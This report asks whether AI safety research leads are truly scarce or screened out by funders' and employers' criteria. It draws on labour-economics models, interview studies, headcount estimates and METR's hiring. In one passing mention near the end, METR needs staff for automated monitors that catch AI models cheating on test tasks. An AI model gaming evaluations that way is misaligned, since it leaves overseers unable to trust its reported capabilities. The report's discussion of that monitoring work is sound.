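# Is the Shortage of AI Safety Research Leads Real, or Made by Funding and Hiring Criteria?

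## What a research lead does and what the dispute is about

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because they pursue goals nobody intended or because people misuse them. Technical researchers in the field run experiments on how models behave, build tools for examining what goes on inside them, and test ways of training and monitoring them. A research lead independently chooses a direction for such work, breaks it into projects, and supervises other people on them.

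People who run AI safety organisations have said for some years that research leads are scarcer than money or junior researchers, and that this limits how fast the field can grow. Critics reply that capable people exist but employers and funders turn them away. Funders who accept the first view will pay for training and wait, while those who accept the second will want to change who gets hired and funded now.

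### The work of a lead

Suppose a researcher suspects that the reasoning a language model writes out before answering often omits whatever drove the answer. A research lead first has to choose this problem over a hundred others, based on a view of what will matter as AI systems become more capable. The suspicion is too vague to hand to anyone, so the lead turns it into a three-month project for two people, who plant a hint to the right answer in each question and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. The lead then supervises the work, which includes noticing that a junior colleague has spent ten days repairing code for a side experiment that no longer matters. The lead also has to judge the results. If the model nearly always mentions the hint, the suspicion may be wrong, or the hint may have been too easy to mention. The lead decides whether to drop the question, run a harder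 test or build the next year's work on it. Outside the large companies, the lead also has to raise money for salaries and computing, usually before there are any results to show.

A research agenda is a connected set of such questions, large enough to occupy several people for a year or more. Research taste is the judgement a lead uses throughout the job to pick promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS runs one of the field's main fellowships, which are selective programmes of several months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. It describes research taste as perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to cultivate.

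A strong researcher on someone else's agenda may run the hint experiment better and faster than the lead, yet have no good answer to what the team should do next. A manager who sets no direction hires, settles disputes, keeps projects on schedule and helps people improve, all within a programme that somebody else chose. Some employers formally separate managers from leads. Google DeepMind has both "People Managers" and "Research Leads", according to a contributor to a 2024 MATS study of hiring needs.

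### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorts people into three types, which most later discussion has used.

Connectors think conceptually and build new research agendas, linking theory about advanced AI to experiments that someone could run today. The study's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators are empiricists who run experiments in quick succession and use what they learn from each to adjust. The study's main example is Ethan Perez, and it also names Neel Nanda and Chris Olah. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers and communicators, helping others produce more.

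None of these types is by definition a research lead. A Connector with no patience for supervising produces an agenda that nobody carries out, and an Amplifier can keep ten people productive only in a direction that someone else supplies. A lead usually combines either a Connector's ideas or an experienced Iterator's taste with enough of the Amplifier's skill to run a team. Whether Iterators can become leads matters to the dispute because they are much easier to find and train. yams and colleagues think that Iterators with enough experience often fit well in roles suited to Connectors, but that some may never lead teams.

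Several interviewees at growing organisations had the impression that research vision and willingness to compromise tend not to go together, so people with both may be especially rare. This is the impression of a few people who were hiring, not a measurement, but it suggests that dividing the job between two people could partly help, with a founder setting the direction and a research manager doing most of the supervision. Where that works, an organisation can grow without finding one person who can do everything.

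### Where leads work and who pays them

At the AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a lead runs a team inside a larger safety department. Senior staff appoint the lead, and the company funds the team. The lead competes within the company for staff positions and computing power instead of applying for grants.

Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research get most of their money from philanthropy. The first lead is normally a founder, who takes the role once a funder agrees to pay and then chooses any later leads. Most small organisations form around one Connector's vision, according to yams and colleagues, so a second person with a different agenda may have little room to pursue it there.

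University departments appoint professors, generally based on their publications across machine learning. The university pays the professor's salary, and the professor raises grants for students and equipment. Jacob Steinhardt, David Bau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell lead groups of this kind.

Small grant-funded teams, often of two or three people, have no employer or department behind them. An applicant becomes a lead when a funder decides to back their proposal, so grantmakers (the people who find, judge and recommend projects for a funder) have an influence over this group that they lack over company teams. Government bodies fit none of these descriptions exactly. The largest, the UK's AI Security Institute, hires its own leads with public money.

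One funder dominates the philanthropic side. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money for AI safety at probably well over half. The main funders are these, with rough amounts for AI safety that overlap where one funder gives through another:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz; its published grants in the area came to about $400 million in 2025.
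- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and directed about $60 million in 2025.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, about $35 million in 2025.
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in the area in 2025 but may give some $250 million in 2026.
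- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays mostly for academic research, about $10 million in 2025.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps.
- Manifund is an open platform on which individual grantmakers decide independently and fast; it moved about $6 million in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.
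- Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, plans four grant rounds a year.

### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists 70 technical organisations and estimates the full-time staff of each. The estimates add up to about 600 people in technical research, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. The largest technical entries were the AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. About twenty entries had three people or fewer.

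McAleese looked at each organisation's website, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. An academic objected that the figure covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out university researchers who do the same work under another name, as well as Chinese institutes. McAleese largely agreed. The list also includes bodies like MATS, whose staff mostly support other people's research, which inflates the count somewhat. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions had raised his figures for past years, and calculated that if the pattern held, the 2025 count was too low by 50 to 100%.

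No good figure for 2026 has replaced it. Zurek reviewed the available literature in late April 2026 and listed a reliable headcount among the things that somebody should publish. Two partial estimates appeared that year. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the safety staff of the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. In June, *PSA* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, which means making systems far more capable than people do what people want. A commenter on *PSA* also counted research on present-day systems and arrived at "probably a few hundred people". The post and the commenter differ mostly because they define alignment work differently. An earlier estimate, 80,000 Hours' *How many people are working (directly) on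 reducing existential risk from AI?*, was also uncertain. It gave about 400 people for research and advocacy together, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

Extending McAleese's count of technical researchers to the end of 2026 at his growth rate gives about 760. Correcting for the suspected undercount raises that to between 1,100 and 1,500. A reasonable guess is therefore around a thousand, give or take several hundred, and a more exact figure would be unreliable.

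Nobody has counted the research leads in the field. In discussing the 2024 study, one of its authors suggested that a manager makes room for five to ten additional Iterators. If each lead supervised that many people, a field of a thousand would need roughly 90 to 170 leads. This estimate is crude, but it shows that the dispute is about a group small enough for thirty more or fewer people to make a visible difference.

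### The two claims

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, probably more than the number of technical researchers already in the field. The case for a real shortage starts from that imbalance. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, concluded that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Even a well-funded organisation therefore hires the few candidates who need almost no supervision and rejects many others who would do well with some. On this account, a shortage of leads would leave many able applicants without jobs, and more money would not help quickly, because research taste comes from years of practice and of argument with experienced people, whose time is already scarce.

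The critics start from the same large number of applicants. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, observed that jobs advertised by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that urges people to enter the field, seem to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, which hardly looks like a lack of talent. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on 25 interviews with professionals trying to enter the field and people involved in hiring, reports that one post drew 670 applications and that others stayed empty for months despite heavy interest. Some interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. The interviews mostly concern operations, communications and other non-research work, so they are better evidence of how organisations hire than of who could set a research direction.

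For leads in particular, the critics have a better argument, which is that employers and funders may not be able to see who could do the job. Zurek notes that new founders typically need credibility to get funding, and usually earn it through the ordinary research career, which is very selective. People who have never had a team have no record of running one, which makes it hard for them to get one. Employers and funders who insist on a record will see few leads, even if several hundred people could do the job. Their reports of scarcity, even if sincere, may not settle how many such people there are.

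Both sides tend to conflate the ability to contribute to research with the ability to lead it, though each needs separate evidence. Excellent credentials, a good score on a programming test or a well-executed fellowship project suggest that someone could contribute. They are much weaker evidence that the person could lead, because in most fellowships a mentor has already chosen the problem or at least narrowed it. Some of the organisations Teichman interviewed complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Applications provide even less evidence of independence than a summer of working with someone.

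A critic who shows that employers reject hundreds of capable people has shown waste, perhaps a great deal of it, but not that any of those people could run a research agenda. Similarly, employers who say they lack "senior people" or "leadership" have not shown a shortage of research leads, because those terms cover research managers, heads of operations and chief executives as well as people who choose research directions. A growing organisation may need a good research manager, but hiring one does not give the field another agenda.

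## What would make the shortage real

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a lasting market condition in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions, at a particular place and time. An organisation can fail to find a research lead without there being a shortage in this sense. If AI safety employers had the money for 150 leads at current salaries and only 120 capable people would take the jobs, the shortage would be 30 leads.

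This definition of a shortage is narrower than the everyday one. It excludes posts that stay empty because the employer offers half the going salary. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, remarked that employers with salary ceilings below the market rate are annoyed when they can't find engineers, even though the ceilings show that they don't value engineers at what engineers cost. Demand includes only posts that somebody will pay for, so a funder's belief that the world needs 300 leads does not in itself create 300 vacancies. Barnow and colleagues use an older term, "social demand shortage", for a market in which supply meets demand but there are fewer workers than society would like. That kind of shortage may matter more for AI safety, but vacancy figures can't show whether it exists, because that depends on a judgement about how much research the world needs.

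Even the narrow kind of shortage is hard to detect. A healthy market always has some vacancies, and no sharp line separates a shortage from a market that is merely tight. The best sign of a shortage is that vacancies increase and stay open longer. Where nobody collects such figures, Barnow and colleagues look at what employers do. They expect employers who are short of people to advertise more widely, raise pay, train newcomers, lower their minimum qualifications, reorganise the work or turn some of it down. The researchers studied four American occupations with a reputation for shortages (home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers) and found no shortage in any of them, perhaps largely because the country was in a deep recession. Pharmacists had been scarce some years earlier, when grocery stores were opening pharmacy counters. Then wages rose, and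 employers wanted fewer pharmacists.

Claims of a shortage of scientists have a poor record. In the 1980s, company leaders and US officials warned of one on the basis of misused data, and the head of the National Science Foundation eventually apologised (Freeman and Salzman, 2018, *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*). *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) looked for signs of unmet demand and found what looks more like a surplus: unemployment among chemists and new PhDs in mathematics and biomedicine had held steady or risen during the 1990s while the national rate fell.

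But figures for a whole profession can miss a shortage in part of it. Folk found persistent shortages of aeronautical and electrical engineers in the 1950s and early 1960s, while chemical and civil engineers were in ample supply. AI safety could likewise have a surplus of junior applicants and a shortage of leads.

### Why higher pay may not end a shortage

When employers compete for too few people, pay should rise. Higher pay attracts candidates and leads some employers to do without, until the gap closes. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a gap could persist anyway. They studied the American market for engineers and scientists after the war, when employers complained of shortages even as salaries rose. Employers take time to raise their offers after posts fall empty. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the pay needed to fill those posts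 keeps rising, and offers lag behind it. Arrow and Capron called the resulting vacancies a dynamic shortage.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets at once. The version for a single market is short. Suppose that demand at any given salary grows by *e* posts a year, that each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by *m* posts, and that employers raise pay each year by *k* dollars for every unfilled post. The shortage *X* then changes at the rate

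d*X*/d*t* = *e* − *mkX*

and settles where *X* = *e*/(*mk*). From then on pay rises by *e*/*m* dollars a year.

In an invented example, demand grows by six leads a year, each extra $10,000 of salary narrows the gap by three posts, and employers raise pay by $500 a year for each post they cannot fill. The shortage rises towards 40 posts. At that level, pay goes up by $20,000 a year, which offsets the six posts a year that growing demand adds. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 20, with pay still rising by $20,000 a year. Slow employers therefore make the shortage larger, but it persists because demand keeps growing steadily.

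A dynamic shortage requires rising pay. If posts for leads stay empty for years while salaries stay flat, a fixed budget or a pay policy may be keeping employers from offering more. Folk describes American public schools that put all teachers on one salary scale and so could not pay mathematics teachers more. Teachers without training in mathematics ended up teaching a substantial share of the mathematics classes. Nonprofits that compete with AI companies for staff may be in a similar position, which is one reason to look at METR's unusually high salaries.

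Higher pay also has to produce more candidates, and training takes time. Economists describe this with a cobweb model, in which students choose a field by its current pay and reach the job market together years later, so shortages and gluts alternate. In petroleum engineering, for example, the oil industry raised starting salaries early this century after decades of little hiring. Freeman and Salzman report that the number of graduates began to climb within two or three years and by 2015 was five times what it had been a decade earlier. By then universities were producing more petroleum engineers than the industry was hiring, and the oil price had fallen. Supply does not always respond this way. Engineers' relative pay also rose substantially in the 1950s, but Folk found no rush of students into engineering.

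Research leads are unlikely to grow in number as petroleum engineers did. Universities can train more engineers by teaching larger classes, but new leads learn under existing leads, who can each supervise only a few people.

### Requirements that grow with the pile of applications

Employers also decide who counts as qualified. In *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches*, Cappelli (2015) examined reports, many from employers' associations, that American workers lacked the skills that jobs required. He argued that such complaints often reflect employers' own choices about what to ask for, what to pay and how much to train. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, he wrote that the usual mismatch is the opposite of the one employers complain about: the average worker or candidate has more education than the job requires. By this reasoning, an AI safety organisation that considers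 only people who have already run a team has partly created its own shortage. However, Cappelli's evidence is about the whole labour force, not research leads.

*Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) gives more direct evidence on whether employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful. The recession that began in 2007 made a good test because unemployment rose by less than one percentage point in North Dakota and by nine in Nevada. The working version (2016) used about 67 million online job advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012 to compare changes in requirements within the same occupation across states. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the share of advertisements asking for a bachelor's degree rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the share asking for four or more years' experience rose by 0.8.

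A weak economy might have changed which firms were hiring, or for which jobs. The researchers therefore compared advertisements by the same firm for the same job title, and found the same pattern. They also studied the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year to the labour force at a time unrelated to local business conditions. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans. In the published estimate, growth in the number of unemployed workers accounts for 18% to 25% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010.

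*Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) found in 82.5 million job advertisements that requirements also fell as the labour market recovered from 2010 to 2014. Each percentage-point fall in local unemployment was associated with a fall of about 0.27 percentage points in the share of jobs requiring a degree.

Employers can reasonably behave this way. In the researchers' model, an employer either takes an adequate candidate now or waits for an excellent one. The chance that at least one excellent candidate applies is 1 − e^(−*n*), where *n* is the average number of excellent applicants per post. If one applicant in a hundred is excellent, that chance is 18% for a post with 20 applications and 86% for a post with 200, so waiting makes sense for the post with 200.

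Employers in AI safety often receive hundreds of applications for a post and could easily have raised their requirements in the same way, but this is an inference from other occupations. More than three quarters of the rise in American requirements had other causes, and the advertisements don't show whom employers hired or how the people they excluded would have performed.

### Four explanations

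Folk listed eight things people meant by a "shortage" of scientists and engineers. Three resemble positions in the current dispute: a limited pool of very able people, a supply that doesn't respond to demand, and able people doing the wrong work. A fourth comes from employers' own criteria.

*Thin supply* means few people could lead, whatever the funding or hiring criteria. *Filtering* means capable people exist, but employers or funders turn them away. *Slow training* means many people could become leads, but the field has too few supervised places to develop them in time. *Misallocation* means capable leads exist but hold other jobs, mostly at AI companies. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

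| Explanation | Pay | Hiring standards | Rejected applicants' later careers | Results when funding expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin supply | Rises for proven leads, with few new candidates | High because the work needs it; people hired below the bar struggle | Few lead good research anywhere | New programmes are much weaker, or money stays unspent |
| Filtering | Rises for people with a record; equally able people without one earn far less | Higher than the work needs, and rising with the number of applicants | Many lead good research once someone else backs them | New programmes are about as good as existing ones |
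| Slow training | Rises, then eases after some years | Employers demand experience that few have had a chance to get | Those who find good supervision become leads years later | Little changes at first; more leads appear later if the money buys supervision |
| Misallocation | Companies outbid nonprofits; better offers quickly attract experienced people | Candidates who meet the bar exist but decline or never apply | Uninformative, since the missing leads were never rejected | General grant rounds bring in few leads; better pay and terms bring in more |

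Pay is the least useful column for telling the four explanations apart, because all of them are compatible with high salaries for people who have already proved themselves. Hiring standards are not much more useful, because employers may not relax them in a shortage. Barnow and colleagues noticed that standards were rising in several occupations with persistently tight labor markets. New pharmacists, for example, had recently begun to need a doctorate.

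The later careers of rejected applicants are more informative but easy to misread. Someone who runs a good team five years after a rejection may have learned how in the meantime, in which case the employer was right at the time. Rejected applicants who never run a team may not have had the chance. Funders' results after relaxing their criteria are better evidence, because people who would otherwise have stayed untested get to try.

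### The marginal grantee

A grantmaker typically ranks applicants and funds them from the top until it runs out of money or of applicants it has confidence in. Marginal grantees are the applicants it would fund only if its bar were slightly lower. They should do about as well as average grantees if the criteria are filtering out capable leads, but much worse if supply is thin, because the funder would already have backed most of the people who could lead.

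Suppose a funder backs 20 of 100 applicants, and 10 of the 20 go on to run productive research programmes. The funder then backs the ten applicants ranked just below them on the same terms. Four or five successes in this second group would suggest that the original cutoff had excluded many capable people, while one or none would suggest that it was about right.

Ten grants are enough to distinguish a true success rate of one in ten from one of one in two. Four or more grants would succeed only about 1% of the time at the lower rate, against 83% at the higher. A milder decline, to three in ten, is much harder to detect. Four or more would still succeed 35% of the time, so a small funder could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

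The average success rate can mislead too, because it includes the funder's safest choices. The rate might fall from 80% among the five highest-ranked grantees to 20% among the five lowest, for an average of 50%. The next ten applicants would then probably do no better than 20%. A funder who kept the original rankings can check whether success fell with rank among past grantees before spending more.

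The case for filtering requires both that marginal grantees do about as well as average ones and that the average is respectable. If only one in twenty funded applicants succeeds, and one in twenty of the next group does too, the grantmaker cannot tell good applicants from bad, but there are few good ones to find.

Even if applicant quality drops sharply just below the funding bar, the criteria may still be screening out capable people. If a grantmaker distrusts unfamiliar research agendas, the applicants just below the bar may be mediocre people with familiar proposals, while capable people with unfamiliar ones rank too low for a slightly lower bar to reach. To find them, the funder would have to fund a random sample of everyone who passes a basic competence check. That would test whether the shortage is real better than funding the next ten applicants would, though it would be harder to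 explain to donors.

A marginal grantee who needs two years of supervision looks like a failure after six months, so evaluators who judge early can mistake slow training for thin supply. A larger grant round also reveals little about misallocation, because people with secure jobs at AI companies may not apply.

Marginal grantees can deserve funding even if they do less well than the average grantee. If a good research programme is worth four times the cost of a grant and a failed one is worth nothing, a funder breaks even when one grant in four succeeds. Thin supply could therefore explain much of the shortage even if funders are also setting the bar too high.

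### How fast leads can produce leads

The slow-training explanation depends on arithmetic that is easy to do with illustrative inputs. None of the following figures is a measurement. Suppose that 100 leads each supervise four juniors for four years, with the juniors' start dates spread evenly, and that one junior in ten becomes a lead. The 400 juniors yield 40 new leads over four years, or 10 a year, so the number of leads grows by 10% a year. In general,

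growth per year = juniors per lead × share who become leads ÷ years of training.

Suppose also that demand for leads grows by 25% a year, slightly faster than the field's technical staff had been growing (21%). After five years there are 161 leads (100 × 1.10⁵) and demand for 305 (100 × 1.25⁵). Nearly half the posts are empty, even though nobody has rejected a capable person and the field has kept training people.

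If one junior in four becomes a lead instead, the growth rate is 25% and supply reaches 305 as well, so the shortage never appears. The result therefore depends on the share of juniors who become leads, which nobody seems to have measured for AI safety.

Changing the other inputs helps less. Cutting training from four years to two, with one junior in ten still succeeding, raises growth to 20% a year and gives 249 leads. Doubling the number of juniors per lead would in theory have the same effect, but each junior would get less attention, and a smaller share might succeed. If 5% of leads leave each year, the original estimate of 161 leads falls to 128.

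Recruiting experienced people from elsewhere avoids the training delay. Ten such recruits a year would raise the original 161 to 222. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes how temporary visas for skilled immigrants allow the number of engineers in the United States to adjust within about a year. AI safety could similarly recruit professors in neighbouring fields or senior researchers at AI companies, if they wanted to come.

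The figure of one in ten could have several causes. Suppose that 240 of the 400 juniors could never lead, however good their training. The other 160 could, but 60 of them get too little supervision to develop. Another 30 become capable leads but take other jobs at AI companies, and employers and funders turn away 30 more. That leaves 40, or one in ten, with all four explanations true at once.

In this invented field, ending filtering alone would produce 70 new leads from each group of 400 and a total of 224 after five years. Giving all 160 enough supervision would produce 64 from each group and a total of 210, if the same proportions were lost afterwards. Both totals are much higher than 161 but far below 305. Ending both filtering and misallocation would produce 100 from each group, just enough to keep up with demand.

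## What employers report, and what high pay has brought

MATS has twice interviewed AI safety employers about whom they need. Both times, most employers wanted people to carry out research that someone else had already chosen, which seems at odds with the claim that the field most lacks research leads.

### Whom employers said they wanted

yams and colleagues spoke to their 31 interviewees in the winter and spring of 2024, for between 30 minutes and two hours each, and promised them anonymity. Safety teams at the AI companies most wanted Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators too. As organisations approached about 20 people, they began to need Amplifiers to manage staff and projects.

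No type of employer put Connectors first. University researchers rated them more highly than companies and small organisations did, but still needed Iterators more. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of original ideas. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, complained that plenty of such people had ideas that weren't very good. Several growing organisations wanted an Amplifier who also had research vision, but they treated this as a bonus, since their existing leaders could set the direction.

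Employers may want few Connectors even if the field badly needs new research agendas, because someone with a new agenda usually has to start their own organisation. Demand for founders comes from funders and never appears as a job vacancy.

John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews. He chose organisations based on MATS's own understanding of the field and covered some governance work as well as technical research. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives almost no counts, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from three organisations or fifteen.

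Technical organisations mainly complained that they had too few senior people to supervise juniors, yet they still strongly preferred Iterators when hiring. These are compatible, because an organisation whose leads have no spare time will want recruits who can work on an established agenda without help. Some of the larger organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them, so more leads would not have helped.

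Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over day-to-day experimental work. Employers' forecasts in this field have little track record, and those from 2024 pointed in no consistent direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS Research replied that it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but were increasingly looking for ones with exceptional research taste.

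### A summit that blamed talent

Leaders of organisations working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) met in early 2026 at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. People sometimes cite the summit as evidence that the field's leaders see talent, not funding, as the main constraint on AI safety. That conclusion comes from memos that attendees wrote and shared. The organisers also surveyed attendees that February, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The survey covered the probability of catastrophe, when highly capable AI would arrive, and which risks and fields deserved more resources. It did not cover whether people or money was scarcer, so nobody can say what share of attendees held this view, or how strongly.

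It is also unclear whether the memo writers were thinking of research leads. Only 15% of survey respondents chose technical safety research when asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy work ranked highest. An attendee who wrote that the field lacked talent could well have meant lobbyists or people able to found policy organisations.

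Critics also objected to the guest list. One estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He thought the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, put memos arguing for those ideas on the reading list, and then polled the readers. Another critic listed groups with a different outlook, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers, and doubted that those groups' sharpest critics of the prevailing view had attended. An attendee thought that about half of those groups were decently represented. The organisers accepted that the event leaned towards one outlook, but pointed out that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent.

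On the question of leads, a more important bias is that a meeting of people who run organisations will include few of the people those organisations have rejected.

### Cheap execution and scarce judgement

Employers say they expect to need more Connectors because AI tools are taking over the execution of research faster than the choice of what to research. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the AI's code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted such code, and somebody then had to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

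METR, which tests what AI models can do, has looked at both halves of this claim. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results on publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models continued to improve exponentially at tasks whose results a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two other tasks that depended on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

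Designing an evaluation is close to what a lead at METR does, since it means deciding what is worth measuring and how. But models were improving at this too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than the standard an evaluation would have to meet for METR's staff to use it.

METR saw a similar weakness when it tested Anthropic's most capable models before release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that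 the model could fully automate AI research and development. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* also gives an early answer of no, based on a new test by the research institute Epoch AI.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research taste in safety work. Experienced researchers scored model-written proposals for safety experiments from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with the favourite 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

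With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 probably did worse than the researchers and probably slightly better than chance. Anthropic has since released stronger models. The test also treats agreement with today's researchers as the right answer, so a model with better taste would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

The same pattern appears outside AI safety. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a much more optimistic analysis, in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeds that of human experts. These tests evidently measure different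 kinds of research taste. A model might be very good at picking the next experiment within a project but poor at judging whether the project is worth a year's work.

If judgement remains scarce for a while, each lead becomes more valuable. A lead who used to keep six juniors busy may be able to direct dozens of agents, and a badly chosen problem then wastes far more work. The field could still need fewer leads, because each could oversee more research. Whether it does depends on how much more research funders want once research gets cheaper. The employers Teichman interviewed seem to expect demand for leads to rise.

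Automation could also make leads harder to train. When agents run the experiments, employers have less reason to pay juniors to run them, so fewer people get the practice that helps Iterators develop taste.

But models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in one year. A junior who starts a four-year apprenticeship in December 2026 will finish at the end of 2030, and by then models may choose problems as well as people do. A funder who expects this should care less about training new leads and more about finding people who could lead now.

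### METR's unfilled posts

METR has also become the field's best-known test of whether high pay can attract such people. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR would ideally grow to many times its size. She said that it could raise the money for this but that the supply of people held it back. METR then had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

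METR was already "investing heavily in hiring" between December and February, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). McAleese had put its staff at 31 in 2025, so about a year of recruiting may have added only four people, net of any who left. That would be growth of 13%, well below the field's average, though his count was rough and an error of three or four people would change the growth rate substantially.

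METR's workload was growing. It had extended its main set of test tasks in January 2026, but by the end of the winter the best models could do nearly all of the extended set. In June its tasks could no longer establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. Each new generation of models makes more work for the people who evaluate them, and Arrow and Capron thought this kind of steadily rising demand could keep a shortage open for years. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said that the lack of people limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason.

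METR may have few recruits despite its high pay because that pay is less competitive than it sounds, rather than because qualified people are scarce. Its president, Chris Painter, described the pay as close to what the AI companies offer, but without the shares. Those shares can be worth a great deal. If a company paid a researcher $500,000 a year in salary and the same again in shares, moving to METR on the same salary would halve that person's income. Anthropic's successful stock-market listing in autumn 2026 has probably increased what its own staff would give up by moving. Economists would not call posts left empty for this reason a shortage, even though METR, as a nonprofit, has no shares to give.

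METR's hiring difficulties also involve staff of every kind, and Barnes did not say how many of the posts were for people who would set a research direction. METR needs people to build much longer test tasks and to improve the automated monitors that catch models cheating. A very good engineer could do either under someone else's direction. The $503,000 is the top of the pay range, and METR may offer it for only a few posts, possibly none of them the ones that stay empty.

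More research money may add few researchers. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists responds slowly to pay. He compared US government research spending with survey data on scientists' wages and found that wages rose when spending did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Part of each increase therefore went to paying the same people more. Goolsbee calculated that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high because they leave out this effect on wages.

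An employer can solve its own shortage of leads by outbidding other employers without reducing the field's shortage. If METR hired five leads from other safety nonprofits, it would have the leads it needed, but those nonprofits would have to replace theirs. Higher pay adds leads to the field only when it attracts people from outside or persuades people who could already lead to start doing so.

### Leads who work for AI companies

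AI companies are the obvious place to look for the people METR needs. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start METR, which now employs 35 people. Painter told Business Insider that more company employees might be willing to join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people METR needs already exist but prefer the jobs they have, which is hard to reconcile with a thin supply.

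Olson's estimate suggested that the companies' safety teams employ a few hundred people. If they employ 300, and each lead supervises five to ten others, the teams have between 27 and 50 leads. Persuading a fifth of those leads to leave would give nonprofits and new groups between five and ten more. That would transform several small organisations, but it would not fill a gap of 60, and it would weaken the companies' safety teams.

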